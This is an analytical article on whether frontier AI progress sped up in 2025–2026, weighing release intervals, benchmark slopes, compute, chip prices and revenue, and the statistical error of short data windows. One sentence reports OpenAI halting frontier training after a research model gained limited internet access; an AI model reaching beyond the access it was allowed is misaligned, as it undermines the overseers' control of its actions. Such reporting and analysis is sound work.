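The table lists the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It excludes smaller models, coding-only models and restricted previews. Each name counts once, from its first public version. The dates come mostly from Epoch AI, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Epoch AI uses the date of the model version, which can differ from the announcement date by a few days.

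| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
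| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) |

The next table gives the median time since the same company's previous model, with each interval assigned to the year in which it ended.

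| Year | Number of intervals | Median interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 185 days |
| 2024 | 5 | 112 days |
| 2025 | 13 | 87 days |
| 2026, to November | 15 | 56 days |

The typical interval is now less than a third as long as in 2023, although 2023 has only two intervals, which make a poor baseline. The 2026 figure depends on whether Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 belong in the table. Anthropic marketed Opus 5 as nearly as capable as Fable 5 at half the price, and Opus 5.5 as a match for Fable 5.1 on most work. Without these two cheaper models, the median interval for 2026 is about 70 days.

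Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, found the same problem with a different count. Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to late September. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. But the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed for either company, because many of the releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of an existing flagship.

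Counting several companies' releases together produces more dramatic figures, because each added company shortens the interval between releases even if none of them is moving faster. A chart that spread widely on X in September showed OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) then added ten Chinese developers and got a new flagship every six days.

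Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted daily releases by early 2027, but at the chart's pace they would arrive around the end of 2032. The gap between releases halved twice in three years, from 73 days to 18, and would have to halve slightly more than four more times to reach one day.

### How interpolation removes the effect

More frequent releases can make progress look faster even on a chart of benchmark scores. Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily by 12 points a year. The company releases its best model every January for two years, then every four months.

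| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases in the year | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average score of the best public model | 0 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Average score with interpolation | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 |

In the second row, the yearly gains are 12, 16 and 12 points. The extra 4 points in year 3 appear only because the public no longer waits a full year for improvements the company already has. Epoch AI removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and reading a score off that line for every day. The yearly gains in the third row are all 12 points.

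Daily scores also stop busy periods from dominating a fitted trend, because equal stretches of time count equally. If each release were one data point, six months with five releases would count for more than a year with one. However, nobody can draw the line beyond the latest record until another model beats it, and a hundred daily values between two releases contain no more information than the two scores at the ends. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 still appears with daily scores, so more frequent releases did not create it.

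### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The time between changes of lead fell from a year to seven weeks, about a sevenfold drop, while the slope of the ECI only roughly doubled. Much of the difference comes from competition. GPT-4 came out well ahead of its rivals, which needed a year to catch up. If three equally good companies each release a model every six months and take turns, the lead changes every two months, although no company has changed its pace.

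The leads are also small. From Claude 3 Opus to the best model of June 2026, the top score rose by about 34 points, an average of 2 points per change of leader. The 90% interval for a recent model's score is around 10 points wide, so some of the 17 changes may be measurement error. The latest leader depends on the version of the index, with GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the early summer version and Fable 5 ahead in the September version. GPT-4 lost the lead by about one point, so how long it led is also uncertain.

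### What else moves release dates

Competition affects when companies release models as well as how long they lead. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said everyone was speeding up, but partly attributed the rush to people returning from their summer holidays. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies also time releases to keep market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic have an extra reason to appear to be making rapid progress, because both are preparing to go public.

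Model names affect the release count more than they should. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a version that scored 4.3 points higher but kept the name, so the new version is missing from the table above. The table does include Claude Opus 4.1, which gained only 1.2 points. OpenAI introduced names for its tiers with GPT-5.6, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* describes Sol as the flagship. Three months later, the flagship was GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol was a cheaper model for everyday use, so anyone still counting Sol models as flagships would have counted one too many.

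Companies can also base several releases on one base model, which is the product of a full pretraining run. Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*, calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first base model trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, almost 14 months earlier. Most of the releases in between were therefore updates, but not trivial ones, since the ECI rose 9 points from o3 to GPT-5.4. The line between updates and new base models may also be less sharp than Jordamøn suggests, because OpenAI's pretraining loss had already started to improve with GPT-5.3.

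Safety reviews can even reverse the apparent trend. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, under a voluntary White House review, and released it to everyone on 9 July, as codingwithroby recounts. The choice of date changes both neighbouring intervals:

| Date used for GPT-5.6 | Since GPT-5.5 | Until GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview, 26 June | 64 days | 69 days |
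| General release, 9 July | 77 days | 56 days |

OpenAI's releases were slowing down slightly when measured by the first date, but speeding up a lot when measured by the second. A list of launch dates also doesn't show that nobody outside Anthropic could use Claude Fable 5 for most of June. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July.

### Internal and public models

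A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

A constant delay between internal use and release moves the whole trend later without changing its slope, but a changing delay can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 12 points a year. If the delay grows from one month to four during the first year, the public sees only nine months of progress, or 9 points. If it shrinks back to one month during the second year, the public sees fifteen months of progress, or 15 points. Progress looks two thirds faster in the second year, even though the company's research has not sped up.

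Anthropic usually released its Opus models straight to the public, but in early April it restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. Two months later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that access has since split further, with Fable 5.2 available to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations.

### The pauses of 2026

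OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, which makes release dates even harder to interpret. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, during the halt.

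Releases therefore looked most frequent while frontier training was halted. A model reflects work done in the months before its release, so any effect of the halt would appear in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about ten weeks, and an 11-day halt could account for a noticeable part of that gap, but only if OpenAI could not make up the lost time elsewhere.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause will distort release dates as a measure of progress. If it lasts, the gap after Fable 5.2 will grow while internal models keep getting better, and the next public model may look like a sudden jump.

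Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. This could slow progress, but a large pretraining run takes months, so the delay will not affect release dates until well into 2027. Smaller experiments are continuing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so a six-week gap in releases would greatly overstate the slowdown.

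### When shorter intervals mean faster progress

Segreto's *The Release Clock* proposes a sensible test for acceleration: the intervals between releases must shrink while the gain per release holds steady. If a company releases models twice as often and each one still adds 4 points, its rate of progress has doubled. The next table applies this test to the ECI scores from early summer 2026 for the releases listed above.

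| Period | Average interval | Average gain per release | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview to GPT-5 | 110 days | 4.7 | 16 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 65 days | 2.2 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus to 3.7 Sonnet | 180 days | 7.5 | 15 |
| Anthropic, 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 68 days | 1.9 | 10 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 | 49 days | 2.8 | 21 |

OpenAI's releases at first became 1.7 times as frequent and Anthropic's 2.6 times, but each new model added so much less that both companies' yearly rate of improvement fell. The last column doesn't depend on which updates count as releases, because it uses only the first and last models of each period.

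Anthropic passed the test in the last row. Its intervals shortened again, the gain per release rose instead of falling, and the rate of gain doubled. The timing fits the break that METR found in late 2025. But with so few releases, one strong model can decide the result. Opus 4.6 alone accounted for 5.9 of the 11.4 points gained in that period, and the pace from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 was about 16 points a year.

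Without scores, we can learn little about the pace of progress from the release dates of the models since then. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. To maintain a pace of 21 points a year, they would have had to gain about 4.8 and 4.0 points, respectively. If each gained only 2.5, Anthropic's progress slowed to 12 points a year even though it released its best models closer together.

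## Compute, spending and prices

A company's models may improve faster because its computing power has started to grow faster, with no feedback from AI. If computing power grows at the old rate and the models still improve faster, the company must be getting more out of each chip, which points to better methods. But this doesn't show whether those methods came from people or from AI.

### How much faster inputs would have to grow

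*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links computing power to capability with two equations. Capability depends on effective compute, *A* · *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms. The algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 − β) · *E*^λ

where *E* is the computing power that goes into experiments, and λ and β have the same roles as in the growth model for takeoffs. Chips therefore contribute once when the company trains a model and again when its researchers test ideas for the next one.

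Suppose *C* and *E* both grow fourfold a year and λ equals β. In the long run *A* also grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If *C* and *E* start growing eightfold a year, effective compute eventually grows 64-fold a year, which is 1.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the rate of progress with chips alone would require *C* and *E* to grow 16-fold a year. A one-off increase in experiments has a faster effect, but it fades as ideas get harder to find. The model leaves out researchers, so it can't represent help from AI, but it roughly indicates how much inputs would have to change to explain a doubling in the rate of progress.

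The 2024 acceleration is an example of the second case. Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons at about the same rate. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, apparently without faster growth in compute. Better methods are the natural explanation, and they came too early for AI to have contributed much to them.

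Even then, the two inputs that Epoch AI mentions, reinforcement learning and computation per answer, did speed up. Steady growth in total compute can hide this. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 16% after three years and 98% after five. From then on it can grow only as fast as the total, and any speed-up that came from raising its share ends.

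### How fast inputs are growing

The three- to fourfold figure describes training compute for the largest models. METR found that this growth has not sped up at Anthropic, but no one has done a comparable inspection of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown somewhat faster. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the increase at 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and spring 2026, or almost fivefold a year. The yearly rate is an average over the whole period, so it can't show whether growth sped up.

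The nearest figure for spending on data centres is the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Powell's *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble* gives about $130 billion for 2023 and an estimated $730 billion for 2026. Some of this money is spent on warehouses and offices, and some is spent outside the United States. The two totals imply average growth of 78% a year, but they can't show whether the growth rate rose over the period.

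Computing capacity has grown much faster than spending, and better chips explain only part of the difference. The price of computing power has historically fallen about 30% a year, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as the year before. Combined with a 78% rise in spending, that would increase capacity about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate Second Thoughts reports. The periods don't match exactly, but much of the remaining growth probably came from chip factories moving production from other products to AI chips and technology companies moving their budgets to AI. Neither can repeat this shift once most of it is complete.

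Spending and chip production also give reason to doubt that total capacity can grow even faster. By Powell's figures, capital spending has risen from 8.1% of the five companies' revenue to 34%, and another fourfold rise in that share would exceed their entire revenue. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic changes to the economy.

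A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's, because most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and thinks Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. A company with 10% of the world's supply could double its share every year for three years before it had 80%. Anthropic's inputs could therefore have accelerated even if the world's did not.

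### How large was Mythos?

Inputs are a more tempting explanation for Claude Mythos Preview than for any other model, but outsiders have to guess its size. Todd infers from its price, which was about five times that of its predecessor, that the model may be about five times as large. Price is only a rough guide to size, since a company short of chips may also charge more to limit demand.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A model five times as large needs five times as much compute if the data stay the same, and 25 times as much if the data also grow fivefold. On the usual trend, a model trained a year after its predecessor would use three to four times as much compute. A fivefold increase in one year would be slightly above that trend, and a 25-fold increase would equal more than two years' growth.

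Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that Mythos took around 10^27 operations to train, which is about in line with the industry's long-term trend. The training run may have been an ordinary size for the industry even if it was unusually large for Anthropic.

The next table shows how one large training run affects a trend. We assume a capability index rises by 15 points a year, half from fourfold growth in training compute and half from better methods. In the last two columns, the company spends four times the trend amount in year 1 and then returns to the trend.

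| Year | Compute on trend | Score on trend | Compute with one large run | Score with one large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 64 | 45 | 64 | 45 |

The company gains 22.5 points in the first year but only 7.5 in the second, when it has no more compute to add. If its compute stayed at four times the trend amount, it would keep its 7.5-point lead and go back to gaining 15 points a year. To gain 22.5 points every year, it would have to increase compute 16-fold each year, which few companies could afford even once, and by year 3 it would be using 64 times the trend amount.

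On the same assumptions, a run about three times above trend would account for all 5.8 points by which Mythos beat Anthropic's earlier trend. Size could therefore explain the gain without the model being implausibly large, but only if compute contributes about half of normal progress, which is uncertain.

Anthropic gave a different explanation when it announced Mythos. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time, and it kept the details secret. If this explanation is right, Mythos is weak evidence for a feedback loop, whatever its size. A discovery and a larger training run could also both have contributed.

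### Did inputs cause Anthropic's speed-up?

One large training run can't explain the progress of Anthropic's later unreleased models, so the debate is now about the company's other inputs. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs have been growing faster, and that this seems to account for a large part of the speed-up. They do not establish how much of it is due to AI.

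This finding does not necessarily contradict METR's conclusion, which is only about training compute. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the cause was not "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Total spending also pays for experiments, staff, data and the AI agents that researchers use. The two findings would both be correct if Anthropic had kept training compute growing at its old rate and spent much more on the rest.

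The claim that other inputs explain "much" of the speed-up is harder to reconcile with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it, which leaves only 20% for everything else. Both could still be right if they classify the same spending differently. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of coding agents, an economist can count that as a larger input, while METR can count it as help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for one input in particular, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets them write and launch more experiments, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to run those experiments on. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

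labour^0.55 · R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles researchers' effective labour and the company doubles their computing power relative to its usual growth.

| Change | Rate of software progress |
|---|---|
| Twice the labour, usual compute | 1.46 times |
| Usual labour, twice the compute | 1.37 times |
| Twice the labour and twice the compute | 2 times |

AI labour explains 46% of the increase and chips explain 37%. The remaining 17% appears only when both grow, because the extra chips can test the extra researchers' ideas. There is no single correct way to divide that 17% between the two. Tadepalli's own estimate for Anthropic puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, and he says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

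It is fair to credit AI indirectly for the chips, since Anthropic would not have bought so many if AI had not made them useful, but doing so gives a poor forecast. AI labour can grow with each new model, whereas experiment compute grows only as fast as the company can pay for chips and factories can make them. If half of the speed-up needs extra chips, a loop that runs on software alone is weaker than METR's 80% suggests. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting R&D compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

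Anthropic's accounts make a large increase in total inputs plausible. Inc. Russia, citing a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and had committed to spend at least $518 billion more over about ten years. That averages seven times the 2025 amount each year. But much of this computing will serve customers, and most of the spending is still to come, so it can't explain an acceleration that began in October 2025.

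Some critics have made the spending argument less carefully. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. That would have been true in most earlier years too, so the argument depends on whether spending growth has itself sped up.

The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which by Cotra's account excludes "acceleration in compute or other inputs". AI only has to be a plausible cause, so the threshold could still be met if AI accounted for just under half of the change. But someone who attributed most of the change to spending could argue that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

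Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. It includes Anthropic's own figures, but only for a single point in time, so they can't show a change in growth. Quarterly figures that separated experiments, final training runs and service to customers would do much to settle the dispute.

### Two prices that move in opposite directions

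Falling prices for a given level of capability are a sign of better methods. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

Prices on individual tests can fall at very different rates from the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. Anyone who compared that test with the average could mistake the difference for an acceleration.

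The cost falls because chips improve, companies train small models to imitate large ones, and competition cuts profit margins. If chips got cheaper at their historical pace, they would account for a factor of 1.4 of the 13-fold fall, and everything else would account for about ninefold. The estimate also covers only abilities that some model already had, so the cost of reaching an old score can fall quickly while the best models improve slowly. The fall would indicate acceleration only if it were getting faster.

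Chip rental prices, which usually fall, have risen. In spring 2026, Todd found that the price of renting an H100 had risen 30% in four months, to around $2 an hour. That is almost 50% more than the roughly $1.37 it would have been at the usual rate of decline.

Chip rents can rise while AI gets cheaper to use. If better software lets a chip do ten times as much work and the rent rises by 30%, each task costs 13% of what it did before. In a takeoff, rents could keep rising and the cost per task could keep falling for years, because each improvement in software would make every existing chip more valuable. Even if the rent rose 30% every four months, it would take about four years to reach the $50 an hour that Todd uses as a typical office wage.

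An ordinary shortage of computing power can look like the early stages of a takeoff. Coding agents became popular quickly and data centres take a long time to build, so demand can exceed supply for a year or two with no change in the rate of research. If that is the cause, chip rents should fall again once new data centres open. A takeoff would be the better explanation if rents kept rising while supply also grew fast, especially rents for old chips such as the H100, which normally lose value as better ones arrive.

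Two accounts suggest that the shortage of computing power lasted from the spring into the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, told the *Economic Times* that the supply of computing power was limiting the market. Both accounts are at least as consistent with a supply shortage as with a takeoff. Neither gives a price per chip-hour, so they can't show whether the 30% rise continued, slowed or partly reversed.

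### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies can train a model to do well on a test, but customers who keep paying must be getting something from it. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast. The table shows run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or other short period scaled up to a full year. The figures come, in order, from Hu's *Les objectifs ambitieux de revenus d'Anthropic pour 2026*, Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Alberto's *Weekly Top Picks #114* (2026) and Inc. Russia.

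| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth since the row above, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | – |
| July 2025 | nearly $4.5 billion | about 13-fold |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | about 8-fold |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | about 28-fold |

Anthropic had not expected the last figure. Hu reported that in October 2025 the company's internal target for 2026 was $20 billion, or $26 billion if things went very well.

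Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. At an annual rate, that is a drop from 35-fold growth to 4.7-fold. Fortune reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Progress in Anthropic's models did not slow along with its revenue growth. The three unreleased models that METR placed on the steeper trend finished training between July and October.

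Capacity is one likely reason for the difference. Todd had already doubted in the spring that Anthropic could find enough chips to sustain its growth. Anthropic also earned nothing from the public on its best models while it kept them internal. But Murphy argues that revenue can grow without smarter models, as more people use existing ones and agents work for longer. He thinks a 20–30% slowdown at the frontier would not change the company's economics. Murphy's firm owns a large stake in Anthropic, but his argument is sound, so fast sales growth is poor evidence of fast research.

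Shifts in market share can also make revenue growth appear to accelerate. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose Anthropic starts with 10% of the two companies' combined revenue and grows tenfold every year, while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up, because Anthropic makes up more of the total each year.

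Revenue matters more as a source of future inputs. Better models bring in money, the money pays for chips, and the chips help produce better models. This loop can make progress accelerate even if people do all the research, and on a benchmark chart it would look much like recursive self-improvement. But the loop depends on customers and lenders, and Anthropic's commitments make it fragile because about 80% of the $518 billion is due whether or not the company uses the capacity.

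## Why a few months of data mislead

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin said in July 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing 116-fold a year, based on the previous three months. In the third quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 4.7-fold. Benchmark slopes can vary almost as much when they are based on a few models. Three months of data are therefore weak evidence for or against an acceleration.

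### The error in a slope

Even if AI improves at a perfectly steady pace, some models land above the trend and others below it, so a line through a few of them will be too steep or too flat. The standard error of the slope is the typical size of that mistake:

standard error = σ / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

Here σ is the scatter, or how far a model's score typically lies from the true trend. A model's release date is *t*, the average release date is *t̄*, and Σ means adding up the squared differences between the two for every model.

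Suppose the scatter is 3 index points and four models come out one month apart. Their dates differ from the average date by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 months. The squares of these differences add up to 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24, which gives 2.24 months, or 0.186 years. The standard error of the fitted slope is 3/0.186, or about 16 points a year, which is more than the ECI usually gains in a year.

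In the last two columns of the table, we assume that the true rate of progress doubles, from 15 to 30 points a year, and that we know the old slope exactly. Researchers usually count a difference as real when it exceeds about two standard errors.

| Evenly spaced releases | Standard error of the slope | Size of the doubling in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 3 months | 16.1 points a year | 0.9 | 15% |
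| 6 in 6 months | 7.2 points a year | 2.1 | 55% |
| 12 in 12 months | 2.8 points a year | 5.4 | over 99% |

If the rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the change is undetectable after three months, borderline after six and clear after twelve. Even if the rate stays at 15, about one three-month window in six will show a rate of 30 or more, and another one in six will show no progress.

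The length of the window matters more than the number of releases. Doubling the window with the same number of models halves the error, but doubling the number of models in the same window reduces it by only 20–30%. Many releases within a few months therefore add less information than they seem to.

Three points is a reasonable scatter for one company's models of different sizes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days apart, and Mythos scored 4.8 points further above the company's trend. Record-setting models on the ECI stay closer to their line. In Epoch AI's data, their scatter since September 2024 is only about 1.2 points, which would make every error in the table 60% smaller and a doubling borderline after three months. The pace has still varied a lot from one stretch to the next:

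| Period | Record-setting models | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2025 | o3-pro to GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | 9 |
| October to December 2025 | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.8 | 27 |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.5 | 15 |
| March to June 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Whole year | o3-pro to Claude Fable 5 | 15.0 | 15 |

Comparing the autumn of 2025 with the summer would have shown that the pace of progress had tripled, but by March it was back at its average for the year.

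### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only if someone chose the window before seeing the results. In practice, people start looking after a striking release and put the break where the chart seems to bend. If progress is steady but someone checks four separate three-month windows like the one above, the chance that at least one shows a doubled slope is 54%. If they check four windows for each of three companies, the chance is 90%.

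The size of the break also depends on the date chosen for it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. The higher figure depended almost entirely on Mythos. METR's estimate in November, with seven more months of data, was 1.9.

Keeping only record-setting models adds a bias, because a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to set a record. With a scatter of 3 points, the best of four equally good models will score about 3.1 points above the trend on average, and the best of twelve about 4.9. If companies go from four releases a year to twelve, the record therefore appears to gain 1.8 points even if the models are no better. Epoch AI's April study of the 2024 acceleration also included a check using all the main numbered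 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The check still found the acceleration, so this bias did not create it.

Differences between companies can also look like a change in pace. Suppose six models come out over six months, the first three from one company and the last three from another. If the second company's models score 3 points higher because it trains harder for benchmarks, the switch alone adds almost 8 points a year to the slope.

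Models from the same company may not be independent evidence either. dprkay suspects that some of the unreleased models in METR's chart share a base model with public ones. If twelve releases come from four base models, and all three versions of each have the same error, the standard error over a year rises from 2.8 points to 4.6. That is still small enough to detect a doubling, but too large to detect a 50% increase.

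New benchmarks can change the slope of a trend without any change in the models, as happened when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. dprkay raises the opposite possibility, that a real acceleration might look smaller than it is because indices like the ECI tend to form straight lines. People design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies then train for those benchmarks.

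Some scores are added or revised months later. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 154.0 points. In the September 2026 version, its score is 153.1. That version also includes GPT-5.2 Pro, which was missing from the earlier data and had beaten Gemini 3 Pro in December with 155.1. If the last score in a three-month window changes by one point, the slope between the first and last scores changes by four points a year.

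A longer record may not show what will happen next. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to METR's results and finds that they fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A year of data can show that the slope has risen without showing whether it will rise further.

### Benjamin Todd's five questions

In spring 2026, Todd asked whether the previous three months were the start of an acceleration and concluded that it was too early to tell. He named five things to watch over the following three months.

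| What to watch | Todd's question | Outcome by December |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's 80% time horizon | Does it reach about 6 hours? | Slightly over 3 hours |
| The next one or two big releases | Are they above the ECI trend? | Slightly above, but within the margin of error |
| Anthropic's revenue | Does it keep growing about tenfold a year, or slow to OpenAI's pace of three- to fourfold? | 12-fold growth over the year to the third quarter, but only 4.7-fold at that quarter's pace |
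| AI uplift | Are there better estimates? | Yes, and they are higher, but they still vary widely |
| Compute prices | Do they keep rising? | They did until at least July |

The first result is ambiguous. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, from Blockchain.News, puts the model's horizon at slightly over three hours, about half of the six hours Todd expected. But he put Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos, at about one hour. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, tripling in two months equals more than six months of growth. Todd had chosen six hours because it would mean six months of progress in two months, so Mythos arguably passed his test despite falling short of that figure.

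The next releases also did not settle the question. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about two points above a line through the earlier reasoning models' records, and Claude Fable 5 scored about one point above it, both well within their 90% intervals. In July, Wiblin found that progress on Anthropic's own index had returned to its old rate in the two months after Mythos Preview. He took this as a sign that Mythos had not started a permanently faster trend, but warned that he had only two data points and that the next release could change his conclusion.

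He was right to be cautious, because when scores scatter by 3 points, the slope between two models released two months apart has a standard error of about 25 points a year. His data could hardly distinguish the old pace from double it. In November, METR added three unreleased models and found that Anthropic's faster trend had continued, although a jump at Mythos may still explain part of that trend.

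The evidence on uplift changed the most. Later estimates from Kwa (2026) and METR's inspection put AI's contribution higher than Todd did. But they also describe later models, so they do not show that Todd was wrong about the spring.

Chip prices kept rising for a while. By July, Wiblin reported that renting an H100 cost 50% more than in December and slightly more than two years earlier.

By early July, when Todd's three months were up, revenue and chip prices suggested that AI progress was accelerating, but benchmark results did not. By December, revenue growth had slowed sharply, and benchmark evidence from inside Anthropic had become the strongest sign of an acceleration. Anyone who had reached a firm conclusion in July, either way, would have relied on indicators that soon changed.

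### Ajeya Cotra's withdrawn forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because growth seemed to have sped up.

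Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra withdrew her forecast as much too low and made a new guess of more than 100 hours.

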